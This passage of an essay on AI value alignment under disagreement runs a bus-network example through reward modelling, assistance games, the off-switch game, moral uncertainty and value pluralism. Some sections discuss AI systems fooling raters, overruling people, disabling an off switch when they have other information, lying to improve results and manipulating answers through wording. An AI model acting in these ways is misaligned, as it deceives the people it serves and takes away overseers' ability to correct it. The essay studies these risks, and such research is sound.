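Koster and colleagues suggest adding limits to the reward to protect particular groups, much as constitutions do. In the bus case, the town could hold another vote to set a maximum journey time before anyone knew which plans the learner would find.

A Community Notes score protects minorities in a different way, by requiring support from both sides, but the procedure often reaches no verdict. DiResta reports that 88 per cent of notes remain marked as needing more ratings. Disagreement is only part of the reason. Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of such notes have fewer than the ten ratings they effectively need. Where raters disagree, the harm is usually small, because the post stays as it was. In the town, as with bargaining, the lack of a verdict would favour whoever benefits from the present timetable.

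### Agreement that is vague or mistaken

Most residents would endorse the statement that buses should be quick, affordable and fair to every neighbourhood, but that statement would not help the council choose between X and Y. Training a system to maximise endorsement would reward such statements. Li and colleagues expect the same of note writers trained only to raise their score, and warn of a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach, which would bring back some of the novelty that Lehman and Stanley recommend.

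Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can be useful without settling the matter. People may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly, and it can then inform later proposals. This is a reasonable defence of the Habermas Machine as a mediator, but a weaker one of using endorsement as a reward for decisions, because the council still has to choose between two timetables.

People can also agree on something false. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Li and colleagues worry that a model trained on ratings could become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They propose that AI critics and defenders debate each note before people rate it. As in other debates, this would depend on the critic being good enough.

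The record so far is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurate an AI writer remains when it learns to please raters. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 per cent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study came before AI writers. Li and Bakker's raters tended to credit the AI notes with better sources, though Li and Bakker didn't use ratings to train the AI.

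A true note can also get a low score. DiResta, who has been building an AI writer to correct rumours about the 2026 US midterm elections, includes the limits of consensus among the lessons in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Many supporters of President Trump now believe without question that elections are rigged and that fact-checkers lie about it. If raters on one side reject the evidence itself, they will rate a correct note about a rigged-election rumour poorly, and a model trained on those ratings will learn not to write such notes.

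## The view that the good can be inferred though nobody can state it

Some researchers treat votes, purchases and complaints as evidence of underlying values that a machine could learn. A vote itself records a choice among the available options, based on what the voter knew at the time. Most people speak their own language correctly without being able to state its grammar, and linguists work out the rules by studying what they say. Values might similarly guide what people do even though nobody can write them down.

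Supporters disagree about what the machine should look for. Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, look for a person's own preferences. In 2004, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed looking for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Moral realists believe some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants, and a machine might discover which. For a resident comparing bus plans X and Y, the three targets are the plan she prefers, the plan she would prefer if she understood all its effects, and the plan that is really better, though these may not be the same plan.

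### Assistance games

Russell's group studies assistance games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines them as games in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

Suppose a machine is unsure whether a passenger mainly dislikes walking or mainly dislikes waiting, and gives each a probability of one half. She walks past a nearby stop with two buses an hour to a more distant one with six. If people who dislike waiting would do this 80 per cent of the time, and people who dislike walking 20 per cent, the probability that she dislikes waiting becomes

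0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she does the same the next day, it rises to 94 per cent, although she has never said what she prefers. But the 80 and the 20 come from a model of how people behave. If she walks to the further stop because a friend catches the bus there, the machine will assign a high probability to something false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a machine learns from one action depends on its model of the person's whole way of acting. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games that also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

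A system rewarded according to people's ratings gains by fooling them. In an assistance game, by contrast, the reward depends on what the person really wants, and a rating is only evidence of that, so a misleading rating does not increase the machine's reward. In theory, this answers Byrnes's worry about learners that pressure people into reporting satisfaction.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with an assistant that helped people build houses in a version of Minecraft. The assistant did not know which of more than 10^400 possible houses a person had in mind, whereas earlier work had involved fewer than 20 possibilities. Each correct block earned +1 and each wrong one −1. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped, because most of its early guesses were wrong and so it learned to build almost nothing. The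 researchers then adapted AlphaZero, adding predictions of what the person would do next and which blocks would earn a reward.

In simulation, a program that imitated human players completed 70.8 per cent of a house in 200 block moves when working alone, and 79.8 per cent in 158 moves with the new assistant. Real players also needed significantly fewer moves with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one game the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single extra block, it removed the rest.

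The person in this game could see every block of the finished house. During training, the computer could see it too, and used it to score each move. The experiment shows that a machine can infer a goal that someone knows exactly but has not told it. When people cannot state the goal even to themselves, designers have no known goal to score moves against during training.

### Asking before acting

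A machine that is unsure what people want also has a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or prevent it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot first asks the person, who always knows whether the action is good, it acts only when the action is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving its off switch alone, because the person will use it only when the action would do harm.

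People also make mistakes. If the person judges rightly with probability *q*, a good action goes ahead with probability *q* and a bad one with probability 1 − *q*, so

value of asking = 0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4

This is more than 2 only when *q* is above 0.6, which is also the robot's chance of being right if it acts. The two numbers match because the possible gain and loss are equal, so the robot should ask exactly when the person is more likely than the robot to be right.

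A robot that is 95 per cent confident would therefore overrule someone who is right 90 per cent of the time. Overruling people is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot would also overrule people when its confidence is misplaced. They prove that a robot which is certain of a person's preferences will defer only to someone who never errs. Making the robot as unsure as possible would not solve this, because it could not then identify actions worth proposing. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

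Language-model assistants can already use this kind of calculation. In the example above, a perfectly reliable answer raises the expected value from 2 to 6, so the question is worth asking if the time and trouble it causes the person reduce that value by less than 4. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, had an assistant list what a user might mean, simulate the answers to a possible question, and ask it only if the likely improvement outweighed the burden of asking. On household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning. The users in these tests were language models, each with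 a written preference to act out, so again there was a definite answer to find.

The calculation assumes that the action has one true value. If a resident of the centre approves of plan X and a resident of the edge rejects it, neither is mistaken, and *q* has no meaning until someone decides whose benefit the ten points measure. Most of these models also assume that every outcome can be given a single number for how good it is for a person, which rules out options that can't be ranked against each other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for dropping that assumption.

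### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values

What a person does depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward *R*, and a planner *p*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. Take a passenger who always catches the fastest bus:

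| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Short journeys | She always picks the best option for her |
| Long journeys | She always picks the worst option for her |
| Nothing in particular | She catches that bus whatever she wants |

A perfect maximiser of a reward function *R* and a perfect minimiser of −*R* behave identically. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict what the person would do in every situation. A machine that picks the wrong explanation of the person's behaviour and then acts to help them could do almost as much harm as possible.

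When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help either. Turning *p* and *R* into their opposites takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed version of a sensible account is about as simple as the original. The account in which the passenger wants nothing is among the simplest, because it adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour.

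A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify people's errors. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, whereas the results about mirror images and empty wants are proved, given a programming language that can express such simple steps briefly.

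The natural reply is that people work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest. Assuming that people choose what is better for them more often than what is worse would rule out the passenger who wants long journeys. Reward models already build in this assumption. The Minecraft results suggest that a rough model of people can be good enough for a narrow task.

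Such assumptions bring in somebody's values. If a resident drives to work even though the bus is quicker, someone has to decide whether that reflects a bad habit or a liking for privacy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument. The preferences a machine infers therefore depend partly on who chose its assumptions.

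### Mistaking means for ends

A reasonable assumption can also be slightly wrong, with serious results. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

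When people compare two clips, they consider what each is likely to lead to as well as what happens in it, but the usual method of training a reward model assumes they consider only what happens. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people consider likely consequences when comparing single steps, the learned reward measures how promising a situation is instead of how good it is, however much data the model receives.

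They show the danger with a three-state example, which can be pictured as a bus network. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of roadworks is worth −1, and the day a new line opens is worth 100. Each line takes 98 ordinary days and one day of roadworks to prepare, so a town that keeps building lines gains 99 points every 100 days, or 0.99 a day. Suppose a machine has watched the council choose roadworks and learned to value each day of them at +2. By its measure, building lines earns 102 points every 100 days, or 1.02 a day, while endless roadworks earn 2 a day. The machine will therefore choose roadworks every day, and the town will lose a point a day.

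An error of 3 points on a scale that runs to 100 was enough to produce the worst possible policy. This result depends on the best state being hard to return to and the unpleasant step towards it being easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues expect real environments to share these features, but their proof covers only the simple case. They also think their exact definition of the error is too strict for most real environments. The townspeople would also complain about the digging long before a year had passed, but the error would be harder to catch where people expect the means to take decades, as with saving or research.

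### What people would want if they knew more

People's behaviour can also fall short of their own standards. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is meant to correct for this by aiming at what humanity would collectively want if people were better informed, more rational and more united. Ito made a guess of this kind in holding that better-informed Bostonians would have favoured the new school timetable. A machine that could predict such a judgment could act on it before every parent had studied the plan.

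But nobody can observe the fully informed parent. The prediction depends on which facts the machine supplies and what it counts as clearer thinking. The proposal also works only if people's wishes would then converge, and whether they would is an empirical question.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also aim to look past what people's behaviour reveals. They point to *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in much of the Arab world. In a 2019 survey, 54 per cent of people in Lebanon had used connections to obtain public services. Kazeev and Phan consider this a rational response to bad institutions rather than evidence that people want to live under them. A system that learned from this behaviour would help users trade favours and so help preserve the practice. Chatbots have a similar problem, because users say they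 want honesty but give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

Their alternative to extrapolation is a minimum standard that every AI system should meet whatever its users prefer. Competence is the objective, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are limits on how the system may pursue it. Honesty has to be a limit because a system rewarded only for results might learn to lie when lying improves them, for instance by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. If the system cannot meet all the limits, it should refuse.

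Critics object that this standard is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part has an outside check: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against the system's own probabilities, and lawfulness by whether rules are applied predictably. This is a good reason to think that people can test the standard, but a weaker reason for someone with other priorities to accept it.

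The proposal also does not settle contested goals. Kazeev and Phan treat choices such as growth versus conservation as legitimate trade-offs, on which a system should present the range of reasonable views. The choice between bus plans X and Y would be another such trade-off, and their standard would only stop a system from lying to the council about journey times.

### Learning under several moral theories

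If moral realism is true, a moral truth would settle what is good even if people went on disagreeing. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". But a system that knew what was good might not pursue it. Bostrom added that the designers of a superintelligence would still have to give it its motives, since a highly intelligent machine could just as well pursue something arbitrary, such as making paperclips.

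Until someone finds the moral truth, a learner could divide its confidence among several theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tried this in simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem. Each theory had a credence, the probability that it is correct, and was used to score every action. The utilitarian score counted everyone harmed, while the score for deontology, which judges acts by rules, counted only harm that the learner itself caused.

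The obvious method is to multiply each theory's scores by the learner's credence in that theory and add up the results. Suppose a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the learner diverts it towards one. Under utilitarianism, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. Under deontology, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. With a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism and 0.7 in deontology, diverting totals −1 and doing nothing totals −1.5, so the learner diverts. If the designer writes deontology's scores in units a tenth of the size, its −1 becomes −10. Diverting now totals −7.3 and the learner does nothing, although the content of both theories is the same. Nobody knows how many utilitarian points one deontological point is worth, and there may be no correct rate.

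Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends only on its credence. In one, called Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory. Each learner has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the program weights the votes by credence. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because each learner did best by using its whole budget. In a harder version, the program could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, because that option ranked highest under neither theory.

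The other method, variance voting, rescales the scores so that each theory's scores vary by the same amount on average. For a single choice, this means subtracting a theory's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. With ten people on the track and equal credences, the result is:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Average of the rescaled scores |
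|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Diverting wins as a compromise. But variance voting has its own flaw, which is that adding an action neither theory favours can change the outcome. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, the learner in many cases switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The new action widened the range of utilitarian scores so much that, after rescaling, the difference between one victim and several became very small.

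Ecoffet and Lehman don't claim that either method is best, and suspect that every method has some such flaw. They add that a common scale may be difficult rather than impossible to find, and that researchers might infer one from how experts decide hard cases. In their experiments, people wrote the theories' scores and set the credences. The learner found a compromise between the moral views it was given, but learned nothing about which was true. Ecoffet and Lehman hope that later systems will revise their own credences and even become "superhumanly ethical", but they leave open what evidence such a system could use.

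### Judgement that nobody can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic on the values of its model Claude, but his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives only his own views. He describes philosophy as partly a way of extending familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases, and advanced AI systems will meet many cases that people never have. He expects sufficiently capable systems to know how people would extend their ideas on reflection. His main concern is whether training can make them reason that way when they act.

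This is unusually hard to train in ethics. Researchers can test a forecasting system on short-range predictions before they trust its longer ones, but for ethical questions, Carlsmith writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". Researchers can record when people reach a consensus, but not whether it is right. Carlsmith also thinks some ethical questions may have no objectively correct answer, and that people could still care a great deal whether machines answer them in a human way. People might also extend the same values differently, in which case designers would have to choose whose way of reasoning to teach.

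A machine that is unsure can often ask, but Carlsmith thinks asking will fail in some of the most important cases. His main example is manipulation. A very capable system might foresee that a person will answer yes to one wording of a question and no to another. The deference calculation treats *q* as a fact about the person, but here the machine influences the answer by choosing the wording. To ask fairly, it would already need a sound idea of what counts as manipulation.

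Carlsmith doesn't think machines need perfect philosophy. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time and usually recover, and it takes no subtle theory to recognise that a system should not lie about its motives. He suggests training systems on excellent examples of people reasoning through real dilemmas, having the best human judges assess the results with AI assistance, and studying how systems change their views when they have time to reflect.

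Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It argues that machines could make quick progress in philosophy because the subject needs no laboratory, and that they could probably copy whatever allows people to gain philosophical knowledge. Copying could plausibly bring a system up to the level of the best human judges, and researchers could test this by comparing its judgments with theirs on new cases. It would be harder to confirm that a system had surpassed them. Winning the game helped to vindicate AlphaGo's move 37, but if a machine rejected a moral view that nearly everyone holds, there would be no comparable result to show whether it was right.

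## The view that contested values leave nothing definite to learn

Some sceptics think that the trouble with contested questions goes deeper than the lack of a test, because there may be nothing for a machine to be right about. They accept that a learner can earn more and more reward, but they doubt that the reward measures anything people in general would have to call good. Their argument has four steps:

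1. Training needs a signal that ranks outcomes, so that the learner can tell which of its attempts did better.
2. Where a goal is contested, people have no ranking in common.
3. Any signal therefore enforces somebody's ranking on everybody else.
4. When the learner succeeds, it succeeds only by that ranking.

For example, a learning system rewarded for a short average journey will settle on bus plan X, but residents on the edge of town will not consider that a success.

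Some of these steps claim a little too much. Training does need a ranking, and even novelty search ranks results by how new they are, but the ranking may have gaps. A learner can improve as long as the signal ranks some pairs of outcomes. The signal also need not match any particular person's ranking. The rule that Koster and colleagues trained on simulated votes did not belong to any single philosophy of justice, and a council could toss a coin between X and Y. The sceptic can still say that training on the signal imposes one ranking among many on people who hold the others.

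The sceptic's argument depends mainly on the claim that people have no ranking in common. But two people can rank things differently because one of them is mistaken, in which case there is still something definite to learn. To rule this out, the sceptic has to argue that no ranking is the correct one.

### Ends that conflict

Isaiah Berlin gives a well-known reason for this view in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), where he argues that the study of politics exists because people disagree about the ends of life. Where they agree, "the only questions left are those of means", and these are technical. A learner could answer such questions for a town that wanted only to carry as many passengers as possible. The transport planners' remark that the choice between ridership and coverage has no technical answer closely fits Berlin's distinction.

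Berlin also denies that everything people rightly value must be compatible. In the same lecture, reprinted as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, he writes that people face choices between "ends equally ultimate", where achieving some means sacrificing others. On this view, a resident who wants quick journeys for most people and a neighbour who wants no district cut off can both be right about what is valuable. More evidence would not prove either of them wrong, and the town loses something valuable whichever plan the council picks.

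But when two goals conflict, people can still rank some of the options. Someone can regard speed and access as separate goods and still be sure that saving one minute in the centre isn't worth an extra hour at the edge. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that, for some pairs of options, no ranking is correct.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

Philosophers often call such options incommensurable. Chang (2013) writes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas." In a weak sense, it means that nobody can say how much better one option is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who is sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal but cannot say by how much. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the word in a stricter sense, for options that are incomparable,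 meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

It is easy to find options where neither seems better, but harder to show that they aren't simply equal. The small-improvement argument, one of two that Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses, is meant to do this. Suppose a woman is choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, and after careful thought she judges that neither is better. The accounting firm then offers her another £500 a year. The new offer is clearly better than the old one, but she still doesn't think it better than skydiving. Yet if the two careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have tipped the balance:

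if *v*(accounting) = *v*(skydiving) and *v*(accounting + £500) > *v*(accounting), then *v*(accounting + £500) > *v*(skydiving)

She rejects the conclusion, so the careers were not equal to begin with. No set of single numbers can represent her judgements.

A reward model would still assign scores to her options. Suppose she has to choose every time, compares each pair equally often, and picks at random when neither option seems better. Suppose also that when she compares the two accounting jobs, she picks the one that pays £500 more 95 per cent of the time and the other by mistake. The usual formula then fits best with scores of −0.66 for accounting, 0 for skydiving and 0.66 for the better-paid accounting job.

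| Comparison | How often she picks the first | What the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting + £500 against accounting | 95% | 79% |
| Accounting + £500 against skydiving | 50% | 66% |
| Skydiving against accounting | 50% | 66% |

The model's scores imply a preference in the two comparisons where she had none, and a learner trained on the model would recommend the better-paid accounting job. Collecting more choices in the same proportions would not change the scores.

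The argument assumes that her judgement is correct, but she might just be unsure. Somebody who knew too little about either career would hesitate in the same way, and £500 would rarely be enough to remove the doubt. In that case, she may have a ranking that a month in each job might reveal. Philosophers also disagree about what follows if she isn't merely unsure. Chang holds that the careers can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, whereas Raz's definition makes them incomparable. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes parity and incomparability from indeterminacy, where it is vague whether one option is better. For a learner, these distinctions matter less than whether she is simply ignorant, because only then is there something to find out.

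The careers also differ from the bus plans in that the woman has no ranking of her own, whereas each resident may have a firm one even though the town has none. The small-improvement argument therefore shows how a single person's values can leave a question open, but not that disputes between people are open in the same way.

### Plans that nobody can finally test

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion about public policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They call policy problems "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science developed to handle. In a society with many outlooks, they write, there is no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. They add that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems unless someone first imposes severe qualifications.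 Choosing a reward imposes such a qualification. Once the council has decided to minimise the average journey, its problem is tame and a learner can solve it, but the council has already made the disputed choice.

Two of the ten properties they list affect whether people can learn by trial and error. According to a summary by FoAM, a network of art and research studios, a wicked problem has "no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution", and every attempt to solve it is a one-shot operation, with no opportunity to learn by trial and error.

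The second of these claims is too strong for buses. A town can try plan Y on a few routes for six months and then go back, and it can simulate thousands of plans. It has much less room to experiment with a new railway line, or with anything that affects where people buy homes.

The lack of an ultimate test is a harder problem, because a decision keeps having consequences. Suppose a new transport line means two years of roadworks and then faster journeys for decades. It looks worse than doing nothing if measured after one year, and much better if measured after ten. Someone has to choose when the learner receives its reward. A shopkeeper who expects to go bankrupt during the roadworks can accept every forecast and still object to waiting ten years to judge the line.

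### Whose ranking AI research uses

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined the values behind 94 papers, published between 2016 and 2024, on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent did not say whose values the system should follow. As a more candid case, they quote Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. That team wrote that its method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", which is what the sceptic means by enforcing somebody's ranking.

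The percentages need some care. Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations from four well-known works, including the backflip experiment. All four rely on human preferences, so a high figure for preferences was likely from the start. Their annotators also agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 53 per cent of the time on whether it described them "thinly", as abstract quantities, or "thickly", as part of a way of life. The survey is good evidence that designers in this tradition rarely say whose ranking they use, but it cannot show that no ranking would be widely shared.

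### What the sceptics would accept instead

Smart and colleagues object mainly to treating preferences as values. They would rather start from anthropology, which studies what people value in particular cultures and situations. Others who use the same argument reject different things, and most of them accept that some kind of learning is possible.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using a single number for everything a person cares about. They imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom, and who may be unable to rank the two. They cite experiments as evidence that people do have such gaps in their preferences. But they think a single reward is reasonable for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people readily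 weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead for the standards of a good assistant, who leaves a hard choice open and helps the person make it with better information.

They also point out that many raters already judge by this kind of standard. A rater can pick the answer that follows the instructions better without preferring it or thinking it better for the world. People who disagree about politics can agree on whether a summary is accurate. When raters apply a shared standard for a particular job, the training signal reflects something fairly definite, though people may still dispute the standard.

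Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws a harsher lesson from Berlin, that there is "no right weighting to know" when values have no common measure. A written principle such as "be helpful and harmless" includes both values but leaves the conflict between them unresolved. But Spizzirri mainly criticizes specifications that people fix and then stop revising. These are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, but they become dangerous in autonomous systems, which can change the meaning of the words their designers used. Suppose an assistant must get the user's consent, and it becomes so good at building rapport that users approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still satisfies the definition of consent, but that definition no longer protects what the designers cared about.

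Spizzirri argues that regular retraining would not be enough, because the system pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values, and understanding of them, develop continuously through interaction with people. The proposal leaves open whether anyone can build such a system, and concedes that it would still have to choose between conflicting values each time it acted. It would therefore still enforce a ranking with each decision. The people it overruled would have a better chance of changing the next decision, provided the system kept learning from them.

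In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They compare it to the parallel axiom in geometry, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent system. They treat disagreement as permanent and ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

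Leibo and colleagues go further than most sceptics and don't assume that people will converge even on factual questions, because communities differ over what counts as good evidence. This is the least convincing part of their case. A resident who rejects the simulator's journey times disagrees with the council in a different way from one who accepts them and still wants plan Y. Leibo and colleagues make a similar distinction themselves, between disputes that better information might resolve and those rooted in incompatible values.

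Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to behave appropriately in each setting, much as people do. A mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support service. What a group accepts is a fact about that group, which a system can learn from people's approval and disapproval without anyone settling which jokes are good. For this, Leibo and colleagues want systems to have more information about their setting and to keep adapting. They also want communities to shape the rules of the systems they use, and several overlapping authorities to share control. But groups' norms can conflict, as in their example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A system could learn both groups' norms without learning which should prevail.

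### Harms and gains that people agree on

People who disagree about which outcome is best often agree that some outcomes are terrible. Leibo and colleagues accept that peaceful societies rely on widely shared condemnation of acts such as war crimes, though they regard that condemnation as a product of history rather than a timeless truth. The difference hardly matters for training, because a penalty that nearly everyone supports doesn't impose one faction's ranking of outcomes on the rest.

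Such agreement weakens when someone has to make it precise. Leibo and colleagues use the example of preventing human extinction, which sounds like a goal everybody shares. Pursuing it requires deciding what sacrifices people should make now and which parts of human life must survive, and they cite research on people who put sacred values above survival. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that if most raters fail to notice a form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will also cause harm. Agreement about harms also leaves acceptable options unranked. Everyone in the town may rule out a bus plan that strands people overnight, but they would still have to choose between X and Y.

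Some changes are improvements by everyone's standards, such as a bus plan that beats both X and Y on both measures. These changes are an exception to the claim that a learner succeeds only by somebody's ranking. They may be common where people have explored few of the possibilities, and nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of Bloomington's possible bus networks. But once a good learner has found every change that helps one group without hurting another, only trade-offs remain, so better search can leave a town with a larger share of contested choices than it had before.

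### Acting only where rankings concur

A system can also keep several rankings and act only when they all favour the same change. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives a technical form of this idea for one person with several aims. It represents the aims by separate scales of value, ν₁ and ν₂, and never adds them together. A new option *x* beats the present one, *o*, only if

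ν₁(*x*) > ν₁(*o*) and ν₂(*x*) > ν₂(*o*)

If one scale favours *x* and the other favours *o*, the machine treats the two as incomparable and does not act on its own.

The paper's case for this begins with forced choices. Suppose accounting scores 8 for pay and 4 for enjoyment, while skydiving scores 5 and 8. A woman who weights pay by *w* and enjoyment by 1 − *w* will choose accounting when *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If *w* drifts between 0.5 and 0.65 from day to day, her choices will flip. A machine that assumes a single scale will classify some of her choices as mistakes, although she never picks an option that is worse on both scales. The paper proves that if the machine is also certain of its estimate of what she wants, deferring to her is never its best option. If she may answer that she cannot compare two options, and she is otherwise rational, deferring to her is at least as good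 as acting at once or doing nothing. Researchers often collect preferences without allowing that answer, or discard it, as in the backflip experiment.

The same test can compare groups of people. Suppose people in the centre and people at the edge of town rate X and Y out of ten as before, and also rate the current timetable and a new plan, W.

| Plan | Centre's rating | Edge's rating |
|---|---|---|
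| Present timetable | 5 | 2 |
| X | 9 | 3 |
| Y | 6 | 5 |
| W | 8 | 6 |

Both groups prefer any of the new plans to the present timetable, and both prefer W to Y, so the system can discard Y. It cannot choose between X and W. If it waited for the groups to agree, it would keep running the timetable that both like least. If it made any change that both groups welcomed, the order of proposals would determine the outcome. A town that adopted X first could never move to W, because the centre would be worse off, whereas a town that adopted Y first could move to W but never to X.

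Agreement also becomes rarer as the system keeps more rankings. If ten groups each had an independent 50% chance of welcoming a change, all ten would welcome about one change in a thousand. Real groups share many interests, so the true figure would usually be higher, but someone still has to decide how many groups to count.

Spizzirri objects that this method only postpones the choice. A system that keeps several rankings must eventually pick one action. It can use a hidden weighting, follow an arbitrary rule or ask people each time, which is impractical when it makes many decisions. The objection is strongest where doing nothing is harmful, and weaker where the system can safely leave things as they are or where the open choices are few enough for people to make.

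### Deciding without agreement

Institutions make such choices all the time. Leibo and colleagues point to courts and to legislatures, where people who disagree on most issues still pass laws. Losing parties may respect the process, as voters do, but Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that legitimacy isn't the only reason people comply. Some comply out of habit or self-interest, and others because the state forces them to, as when the US federal government enforced school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*.

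A council can therefore give a learner a definite target without claiming that everyone shares it. The sceptic is right that the target is still the council's ranking, but residents on the losing side can judge whether the system carried out the decision faithfully, and they can try to change it at the next election. LaCroix's (2026) *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* applies the sceptic's last step to how people assess AI systems. On this account, they should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and the people affected need continuing ways to contest the answer. A system can be accurate and transparent and still be misaligned for one group because it serves the goals of another.

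Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider what to do when institutions do not produce a decision. When a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own system. When a system could seriously harm others, they hope the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards, which should be easier to agree on than a complete ranking of outcomes. A system could also follow the rules people would have agreed to if they had bargained, but then someone has to predict what those rules would have been.

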